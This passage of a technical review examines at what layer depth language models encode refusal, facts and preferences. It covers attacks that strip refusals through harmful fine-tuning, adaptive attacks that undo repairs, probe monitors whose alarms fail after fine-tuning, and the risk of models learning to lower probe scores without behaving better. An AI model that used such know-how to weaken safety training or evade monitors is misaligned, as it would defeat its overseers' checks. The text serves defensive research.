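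With layers frozen, OLMo-2-7B kept 95% to 98% of refusals after 25 examples, compared with 10% to 18% without freezing. Protection was only partial in Tulu (21% to 52%) and Qwen2.5-14B (33% to 60%). Yi kept 85% to 93% after 10 examples, but freezing layers at the other end worked nearly as well, so this result does not support choosing layers by recovery depth. OLMo-2-13B provides no test at this level because 5 or 10 examples did not reliably remove its refusals even without freezing.

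A company that fine-tunes models for customers is more likely to receive mostly ordinary data with a few harmful examples in it. Lee and colleagues imitated this by training Llama on 100 examples in different mixtures:

| Harmful share | Refusals, no freezing | Refusals, layers 0–17 frozen | Refusals, same number frozen at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
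| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

At the 5% share, the frozen model also learned the ordinary task almost as well as the unrestricted one, judging by how well it predicted reference answers. Freezing is therefore a reasonable precaution against accidental contamination, but it offers little protection against anyone who can choose how much harmful data to include.

Removing harmful examples before training might keep their number low enough for freezing to work. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* finds safety-sensitive layers and uses their representations to spot training examples likely to weaken refusal, rather than relying on those layers to resist change. A test would need to show that the filter catches enough harmful examples, since only about 15 examples separated success from failure in Llama.

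### Repairing refusal, and five checks

A developer can also try to reverse the damage instead of preventing it. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024) reports that safety-related activations in fine-tuned models remain similar to those in the original model. Its method takes directions associated with safe replies from the original model and applies them to the fine-tuned one. In models fine-tuned on toxic data, this cut harmful replies from 60% to below 1%.

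Lee and colleagues had less success when they added the healthy model's refusal direction back at several layers. In Llama, the best version raised refusals to 37%, compared with 92% in the healthy model. In Qwen2.5-14B, one version reached 98%, but it also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests. A low rate of harmful replies therefore does not by itself show that a model can again tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The best layer for adding a direction may also depend on how the examples are worded, as Le and Le found.

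In another repair, Lee and colleagues broke the weight change from fine-tuning into components and removed the two largest. This restored refusals to between 76% and 100% in four models, while removing two random components never restored more than 26%. However, ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair in Llama, and an attack designed to counter it reduced refusals after repair to zero.

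From these failures, Lee and colleagues draw five checks for any safeguard that depends on having located a behaviour:

1. Test it against an attacker who knows how it works. Both freezing and the removal of two components failed this check.
2. Report the range in which it works. In Llama, freezing held with 5 harmful examples and failed with 100.
3. Test it on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything will also refuse harmful ones.
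4. Compare it with an equally large intervention that ignores the location. Against attacks designed to defeat repair, one more elaborate method did no better than simply shrinking the weight change by the same amount.
5. Give the defender a usable warning sign. A detector based on the weight changes flagged only 3 of the 14 cases in which the two-component repair failed in Llama.

The fourth check is especially useful for claims about layers. Freezing more than half of a model may reduce the damage only because less of the model is trained, as probably happened in Yi. Without the comparison, that result would have looked like evidence that the chosen depth mattered.

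### Locating preference tuning

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, looked for the layers through which preference tuning acts. This is training that makes a model favour the replies people prefer. Chaudhury compared the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. The measure was:

margin = log probability of the preferred reply − log probability of the rejected reply

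Copying activations from the tuned model into the untuned one raised this margin, mainly in the middle layers. Chaudhury then tested whether the size of the difference between the two models at each layer predicted the gain, using a regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, which Chaudhury takes as evidence that alignment is concentrated there.

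That coefficient is −0.18, so a larger difference at layer 8 went with a smaller gain. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the change at layer 8 produces the preferred behaviour. The peak in the middle is also puzzling, because copying the tuned model's complete state after the top layer should transfer almost all of its preferences. If copying at layer 8 has a larger effect, the hybrid must favour the preferred replies more strongly than the tuned model does, which could be a side effect of combining two models.

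The evidence also comes from a single pair of small models. Even a solid result would not show that freezing layer 8 protects the behaviour, for the same reason that freezing Llama's lower layers did not protect refusal.

### A probe that ranks correctly but raises no alarm

A monitor can be useful even if it doesn't prevent changes to the model, as long as it still detects harmful requests. Lee and colleagues trained probes on the healthy models to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, using the last position's vector at four depths. They then applied the same probes to the damaged models.

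After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the models had mostly stopped refusing, but probes on their activations still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.995 across 72 combinations of model, depth and training run. A classifier that only counted words scored at most 0.846, and the probes beat it in 67 of the 72 cases.

The fixed threshold did much worse. In 49 of the 72 cases, it classified at most 60% of the prompts correctly. The prompts were evenly split between harmful and harmless, so guessing would give 50%.

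The two results are compatible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a probe scores three harmful prompts 2, 3 and 4 and three harmless prompts −4, −3 and −2, and raises an alarm for any score above 0. It classifies all six correctly. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 5, the harmful prompts score −3, −2 and −1, and the harmless ones −9, −8 and −7. Every harmful prompt still ranks above every harmless one, so the AUC is still 1. But no score is above 0, so the probe raises no alarm and its accuracy falls to 50%.

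Something similar happened in the damaged models. On 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, some probes with the original threshold were right only 33% or 34% of the time. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 33% of the time. The further the scores had moved, the less accurate the threshold was, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

A developer can reset the threshold without any harmful examples. Lee and colleagues set it so that about 5% of a sample of harmless prompts would trigger an alarm. Accuracy on the same 300 prompts then depended on depth:

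| Model | About 30% depth | About 45% | About 60% | About 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81–89% | 79–87% | 69–77% | 72–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 96–97% | 88–91% | 72–75% | 63–70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84–94% | 81–92% | 45–73% | 76–83% |

The lower layers did best, perhaps because the effects of changed weights build up from layer to layer. These figures may be too favourable because the probes were trained on the same prompts. In a test on new prompts in Llama, resetting the threshold raised average accuracy on the two classes from 60% to 71%, but the gain was not statistically significant at the lowest of the four depths. Resetting also lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points in a Llama model that Lee and colleagues had fine-tuned on harmless data.

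Most of the signal these probes detect does not come from safety training. Lee and colleagues trained new probes on three base models without safety training. The probes' AUC was 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 in the corresponding chat models. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' conclusion that the gap in the middle layers comes from safety training, but the methods differ. Li and colleagues compared whole vectors, which reveals a difference only if it is large relative to everything else in the vectors, while a probe can detect a small difference along one direction.

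The probes therefore mostly detect harmfulness rather than refusal. This is useful for detecting misuse because the monitor can be placed below the layer where the model commits to refusing, and it can keep working even when the model no longer refuses.

### Which layer to monitor

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) gives the most direct comparison of depths for placing a monitor. Prompt injection hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a tool's output. The study trained probes on six models and tested how well they distinguished real attacks from otherwise matching clean material in applications absent from their training data.

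The study chose the middle layer before looking at the test results. It was the best layer for Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss and Gemma-4. Its AUC was 0.04 below the best layer's for two Nemotron models and 0.08 below for Qwen3.5, whose best layers were early. The earliest layers generally transferred worst to new applications. The middle layer is therefore a sensible default, but the gap for Qwen3.5 is large enough to justify trying other layers when a developer has suitable test data.

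This result and the better results at about 30% depth in Lee and colleagues' damaged models can both hold, because Lee and colleagues changed the model while the other study changed the application. Middle layers may represent unfamiliar material better, while lower layers may shift less after fine-tuning. A deployed monitor could face both changes, but neither study tested them together.

Other monitors also read a single layer. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, use a linear classifier at what they call the optimal layer, and report that it is more robust than conventional guardrails across several domains and 16 languages other than English. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) defines its probes on the residual stream at one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. These probes need little extra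 compute, because the model already computes those activations when it writes a reply.

Much of the work on improving probes focuses on how they combine activations from different tokens. The high-stakes study compares several methods, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reviews others, including attention and moving averages. A harmful passage may occupy only a small part of a long conversation, so a probe at a good layer can still miss it by averaging over too many tokens.

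Good detection also does not guarantee that a monitor will work on another model or against deliberate evasion. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe for one fixed policy and one target model, and leaves open how well it would transfer to other deployed systems. The study examined misuse by users, not models that try to evade monitoring. The risk of such evasion could grow if developers trained models on probe scores, because a model might learn to lower its score without behaving better.

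## The results on one scale: how far they agree and why they differ

Patching, editing, steering and ablation point to different parts of a model, which makes it harder to choose a layer to monitor or protect. The depths they identify range from 31% of the way through the layers to the very top. Many fall between half and two-thirds, and most of these come from experiments on when earlier tokens stop controlling the answer. A single mechanism can produce much of the remaining spread, because each test responds to a different step of it. Differences between model families are harder to explain.

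### The depths side by side

The table separates four kinds of figure. Earliest sufficient layers and latest effective layers are commitment depths. A peak only shows where an intervention works best, and a crossing shows where two interventions have about the same effect. The patching sweep in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also shows a gradual change. Recovery at the last position rose from below 10% to about 80% between layers 20 and 27, in a model with layers numbered 0 to 35.

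| Study | Intervention | Token position | Behaviour | Model | Relative depth | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | Copy the whole vector | Last | Three-digit addition | Llama-3-8B | 53% | Earliest sufficient layer |
| Lee and colleagues | Copy healthy states into a damaged model | All | Refusal | Six chat models | 47–81% | Earliest sufficient layer |
| *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* | Copy the whole vector | Last | Short-term or long-term preference | A 36-layer model | 75%, for about 80% recovery | Earliest sufficient layer |
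| Xu and colleagues | Copy the whole vector | Last two | First token of a refusal | Qwen3.5-VL-27B | 75%, for half the gap | Earliest sufficient layer |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Remove harm from the request | Effect read at the control token | Internal refusal signal | Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | Latest effective layer |
| Yan | Overwrite the other tokens | All but the last | Three-digit addition | Llama-3-8B | 50% | Latest effective layer |
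| Feucht and colleagues | Copy the whole vector | Starting day | Weekday arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B | 47–53% | Latest effective layer |
| Ben-Artzy and Schwartz | Copy the whole vector | Country name | Capital cities | Three 32-layer models | About 67% | Latest effective layer |
| Hase and colleagues | ROME edit | Last subject token | Facts | GPT-J | At least 89% | Latest effective layer |
| Lee and colleagues | Remove the refusal direction | All | Refusal | Chat models | 100% | Latest effective layer |
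| Meng and colleagues | Causal tracing | Last subject token | Facts | GPT-2 XL | 31% | Peak |
| Meng and colleagues | ROME edit, tested on new wordings | Last subject token | Facts | GPT-2 XL | 38% | Peak |
| Datta and colleagues | R-ROME edit, tested on paraphrases | Last subject token | Facts | Gemma3-12B | 83% | Peak |
| Wang and colleagues | Add an emotion vector | Steered text | Emotional tone | Three multimodal models | 48–74% | Peak |
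| Billa | Add an answer vector | Steered prompt | One-word answers | Gemma-2-2B | 85–92% | Peak |
| Pham and colleagues | Copy one attention output | Last | Disputed facts | Four models | 88–92% | Peak |
| Haim and McNamee | Add a difference of averages | Input word or last | Calendar and clock arithmetic | Three models of 7–8 billion parameters | About 67% | Crossing of two curves |

### Is there a shared window?

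The best evidence for a window between half and two-thirds of depth comes from the rows that track information moving to the last position. In tasks as different as adding three-digit numbers, counting weekdays and naming capitals, the earlier tokens stop determining the answer between 47% and 67% of the way through the model. Csordás and colleagues found a similar change near the middle of an 80-layer model by skipping layers instead of patching them. Refusal partly fits the window too, since healthy states restored it at an average depth of 47% to 65% in five of the six models that Lee and colleagues damaged with 100 harmful examples.

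There is also a plausible reason for such a window. A model has to gather information from the prompt before it can work out the answer, and it then needs some layers to turn the result into a word. If both jobs take many layers, the switch between them will come somewhere in the middle.

But several of the closest matches come from 32-layer Llama models, so they may reflect that family more than transformers in general. Widening the window to 44–75% would take in several of the near misses, but about three in ten depths chosen at random would then fall inside it.

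Small details of an experiment can shift the measured depth by as much as the width of the window. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) applies causal tracing to the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. With the same model and method, the trace points to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", and layer 20 for a sentence about the city's most iconic structure. This example covers only one fact.

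The task may matter too. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed a direction from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at four depths and counted how often the final answer switched between right and wrong. Switches were most frequent at half depth on the maths problems of MATH-500 (40%, or 8 of 20 answers) and at 86% depth on the logic problems of ProsQA (55%, or 11 of 20). The model reasons in writing before it answers, so these results mix effects across layers with effects across tokens.

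The most serious objection is that answers can still be changed above the window, so it can't be where they become irreversible. ROME edits still work at 89% of depth, steering towards one-word answers works best at about 90%, and removing the refusal direction works at the top layer. The evidence supports the narrower claim that when a short answer depends on a few words in the prompt, those words usually stop mattering between half and two-thirds of the way through the layers.

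### One model: Llama-3.1-8B

Comparing results from one model removes differences in size and architecture. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and appears in more of these studies than any other model.

| Finding in Llama-3.1-8B | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Removing harm last lowers the refusal signal (Reblitz-Richardson) | 14 | 44% |
| A healthy state first restores refusal after 100 harmful examples (Lee and colleagues) | 15–17 | 47–53% |
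| The starting day loses its effect at its own token (Feucht and colleagues) | After 15–17 | 47–53% |
| The resulting weekday appears at the last position (Feucht and colleagues) | About 18 | 56% |
| Output-centred vectors overtake input-centred ones (Haim and McNamee) | About 21 | About 67% |
| Logit-lens accuracy peaks for five kinds of one-word answer (Billa) | 25–31 | 78–97% |

In the weekday task, Feucht and colleagues infer that a head in layer 18 copies the starting day to the last position, which would explain why patches at the day's own token stop working after layer 17. The number of days to add reaches the last position earlier, at layer 15. Even a simple question can therefore have two latest effective layers, one for each word the answer depends on.

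Haim and McNamee also tested weekday questions, but their curves cross about four layers higher. This may be because neither of their vectors works well just above layer 17. By then the starting day has lost most of its influence, and the last position may hold the answer in a form that a difference of averages captures poorly. Feucht and colleagues could recover the circle of months at late layers, which fits this explanation. The curves would then cross after the starting day has lost most of its influence but before a difference of averages captures the answer well.

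The late figures for one-word answers come from the logit lens, because Billa gives no best steering layers for this model. Steering probably peaks late too, since lens accuracy and steering effect had rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.93 across layers for arithmetic, geography and sequences. However, lens accuracy for sequences and word transformations peaks at the top layer, where the lens reproduces the model's own output. For arithmetic, it peaks at layer 29, about 12 layers above the point where Yan could already transfer a sum in the closely related Llama-3-8B.

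The close match between the two refusal results, at layers 14 and 15, depends partly on how many harmful examples Lee and colleagues used. The recovery depth varies with the damage, and after only five examples it was layer 12. The match is therefore weaker evidence for a single depth than it appears.

The studies also used different versions of the model. Both refusal results come from the Instruct version, a chat model, while Billa used the base model. Haim and McNamee do not say which version they tested. The gap between refusal at layer 15 and factual answers near layer 29 could therefore come from the behaviour, the method or the Instruct version's additional training.

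Post-training may greatly change the depth at which an intervention works. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors, which condense worked examples of a task, such as forming plurals, into one direction. Patching and steering with these vectors both worked best around layers 12 to 18 in a Llama base model, but around layers 24 to 32 in the instruction-tuned version. Different post-training does not always change the depth, though. Tulu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct share a base model, and refusal returned from layer 15 in all three comparable runs on each.

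### Three onsets for the same 30 questions

Different measurements of the same model on the same questions can disagree by almost half the model's depth about where it appears to commit to an answer. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave the 24-layer Qwen3.5-0.8B questions with two documents that support incompatible answers. In one case, the first document gives 1922 as the year Ireland gained independence and the second gives 1985. The model often answers from one document without mentioning the disagreement.

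On 30 of these questions, Assefa and Cho looked for the layer at which a preference for one document first appears. They used three readouts:

| Readout | Median onset | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-lens preference between the two answers' first tokens | 4.5 | 19% |
| Activity of MLP neurons that predict the chosen document | 11 | 46% |
| A difference measured through attention alone | 15 | 63% |

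The first readout is the log probability of the second document's answer minus that of the first document's answer:

margin = log p(first token of answer 2) − log p(first token of answer 1)

If the logit lens gives the two answer tokens probabilities of 0.2% and 0.1%, the margin is log 2, or about 0.69. An early margin can therefore slightly favor one answer long before either is likely. The lens is also least reliable in the lowest layers.

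The second onset depends partly on which neurons Assefa and Cho selected. About 156 neurons recurred across their training splits, mostly in layers 11 to 14, and as expected, their combined signal begins near layer 11. But the few selected neurons in layer 3 also write along the direction that distinguishes the two documents. Their contributions alone separated the model's choices with an AUC of 0.923, close to the 0.934 for all the selected neurons below layer 13. Some of the relevant writing may therefore happen much earlier than the median suggests.

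Assefa and Cho conclude that the neurons reflect a later stage of commitment, not the first preference between tokens. This is reasonable, but all three onsets come from readings, and the appendix does not define how large a difference counts as an onset. A patch would be more informative. If the choice were already settled at layer 5, copying the last position's vector from that layer into a run that favours the other document should switch that run's choice.

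They did intervene at layer 13, or 54% of depth. Without steering, the model took 51.5% of its answers from the second document. Adding the direction for that document raised the share to 74.7% of the answers that clearly followed one document, and subtracting it lowered the share to 32.2%. Random directions left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. In many cases, then, the choice could still be changed at layer 13, which comes after two of the three median onsets. In Gemma 3 1B, a similar intervention changed only 28 of 960 answers, compared with 2 for a random direction.

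In the same reply, the model also chooses whether to tell the user that the documents disagree. Assefa and Cho could read this choice best at layer 17, just before the reply began, while the choice of document was clearest at layer 13, on the tokens of the answer itself. In 109 replies that left out the disagreement despite an instruction to mention it, steering at layer 17 made the model acknowledge the conflict in up to 29. Adding a second direction at layer 23 raised the number to 46. The model makes the two choices at different tokens, so one question can give two depths.

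Billa's results on Gemma-2-2B show an even larger gap between two readings. For sequences such as the days of the week, a small trained network recovered more than half of the answers from layer 1, while the logit lens did not pass 10% until layer 19 of 26. The small network may have learned to work out the next item itself from the preceding words. If so, its result shows when the information needed for the answer is available, not when the model has the answer.

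### How one mechanism can give many depths

An invented ten-layer model shows how different interventions can report different depths without contradicting one another. It completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" in three steps:

1. At layer 3, the MLP recognises the landmark and writes a code for Seattle, 4 units long, at the landmark's token.
2. At layer 6, attention copies the code to the last position.
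3. At layer 9, the MLP at the last position finds the city with the strongest code and writes 12 units along a direction that raises the score of that city's name.

For simplicity, the landmark's name is a single token, the codes and name directions are all perpendicular to each other, and the other layers do nothing. Edits change the MLP of the chosen layer, while the other interventions act on the residual stream just after that layer. All of them are meant to replace or remove the answer "Seattle".

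| Test in the constructed model | Layers where it works | What it would report |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the state of a Paris landmark at the landmark's token | 1–5 | Latest effective layer 5 |
| Copy that run's state at the last position | 6–10 | Earliest sufficient layer 6 |
| ROME edit at the landmark's token | 1–5 | Latest effective layer 5 |
| Fine-tune one layer's MLP | 1–10 | No particular layer |
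| Steer at the last position with the full difference of averages | 6–10 | Latest effective layer 10 |
| Steer with the same difference, rescaled to length 6 | 6–8 | Latest effective layer 8 |
| Remove the Seattle code at all tokens | 3–8 | Latest effective layer 8 |
| Remove the direction for the name "Seattle" | 9–10 | Latest effective layer 10 |

The patches show that attention moves the code from the landmark's token to the last position at layer 6. A patch at the landmark's token changes the answer only if it is made before this move, while a patch at the last position works only afterwards. Neither patch shows which layer retrieves the fact. To find that layer, the experimenter could copy the output of one MLP or attention layer at a time instead of the whole vector. This would identify the MLP at layer 3, the attention at layer 6 and the MLP at layer 9.

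Editing works at layers 1 and 2 even though the fact comes from layer 3. ROME searches for a value that produces "Paris", so it can write, for example, 10 units of Paris code. Layer 3 then adds its usual 4 units of Seattle code, attention copies both, and layer 9 selects Paris because its code is larger. An edit at layer 4 or 5 works in the same way. Fine-tuning can also act at the last position, so it could add "Paris" at any layer, including layer 10.

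The effect of steering depends on the length of the steering vector, which is the average last-position vector on Paris prompts minus the average on Seattle prompts. After layers 6 to 8, the steering vector contains 4 units towards the Paris code and 4 away from the Seattle code, so its length is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. After layer 9, it also contains 12 units towards one name and 12 away from the other, so its length is about 17.9.

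At full length, the vector replaces the answer at every layer from 6 to 10. But if the experimenter rescales it to length 6 at every layer, it fails when added after layer 9, where it raises Paris only from 0 to 4 and lowers Seattle only from 12 to 8. Reusing a vector from another layer would also change the result. For example, the vector from layer 7 would work even when added at the last position after layer 2, because the code would stay in the stream until layer 9.

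Ablation gives two different answers because the model represents Seattle in two ways, as a code and as the direction for its name. Removing the code stops the answer only before layer 9 has written the name, and removing the name's direction works only after that. Removing either direction at every layer at once would also stop the answer "Seattle" but, as with refusal, wouldn't show at what depth the model commits to it. If refusal directions work partly by raising the scores of words such as "I", this could explain why Lee and colleagues could end explicit refusals by removing the direction at the final layer alone.

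*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes a handover of this kind in a real model that processes images and text. Patching one token at a time could change the answer only at the word for a shape and at a later colon. The shape token held the request up to layer 19. Around layer 20, a patch there moved a pointer to the answer in 36% of cases. The colon token held the pointer from layer 23 to layer 29, and from layer 30 a patch there copied the answer letter itself. Naming a single layer where this model commits would combine at least three events.

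The constructed model gives a testable prediction. If experiments use the same language model, prompts and full-vector patches, the source token should lose control at about the layer where the last position gains it, or earlier if other tokens carry the information in between. The answer should become readable in the output format at that point or later. The weekday results for Llama follow this order. Without such a test, the explanation is too flexible, because it can fit almost any set of depths if retrieval, handover and output can be placed at any layer.

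### Differences that remain

One method can also give different depths in different models, and the example of disagreement within one model does not explain why. With the same procedure and 100 harmful examples, the average recovery depth for refusal was 47% in Tulu-3-8B and 81% in Yi-1.5-9B. The training may have damaged the two models differently, or Yi may form refusals later. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, the best layers for function vectors were 14 to 22 in a Mistral model and 22 to 36 in a Gemma model. Armstrong found that an earlier answer's influence disappeared quickly in Qwen models but gradually in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. None of these studies identifies which feature of architecture or training causes these differences.

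The relationship between two methods can also vary between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares tracing and editing across groups of layers in two diffusion models. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits stayed effective over a much wider range of layers. The strong correlation in LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares average curves, not individual facts.

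Ablation results also differ between model families. Reblitz-Richardson reports that removing the refusal direction only cut Llama's refusals from 90% to 47.5%, but cleanly eliminated refusal in OLMo and Qwen. The removal method also mattered. In OLMo, the weight edit ended refusals on one test set, but projecting the direction out at layer 16 raised the refusal rate on another from 62% to 78%, as 33 of 100 replies became refusals and 17 stopped being refusals. In the constructed example, removing a code can only weaken the answer it represents, but a real direction may have several uses, and removing it can disturb them all.

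Whether steering works may depend as much on how a layer writes information as on where it does so. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied models that write a minus sign where a plus belongs, or the reverse. Some layers always pushed towards the same sign, and subtracting a direction could counteract them. Others amplified whichever sign the model had already chosen, and these resisted the same intervention. Two layers at the same depth could therefore respond very differently to steering, even if patching showed that both were important.

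The most useful missing experiment would apply all four interventions to the same model, prompts and token positions, at every layer and with the same threshold for success. Existing studies compare at most two or three of these methods, and they often change the task or the measure too. Researchers could begin with factual questions on the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, to separate the effect of the method from that of chat training. Repeating the test with answers several tokens long would show whether the depths found for single-word answers also hold for longer ones.

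The main missing test for refusal would remove the refusal direction only up to a chosen layer and copy healthy states at the same layers and tokens. Scoring complete replies would show whether both interventions change more than the first word of the reply. Repeating the test in several model families, with matched amounts of safety training, would help separate the effects of architecture and training.
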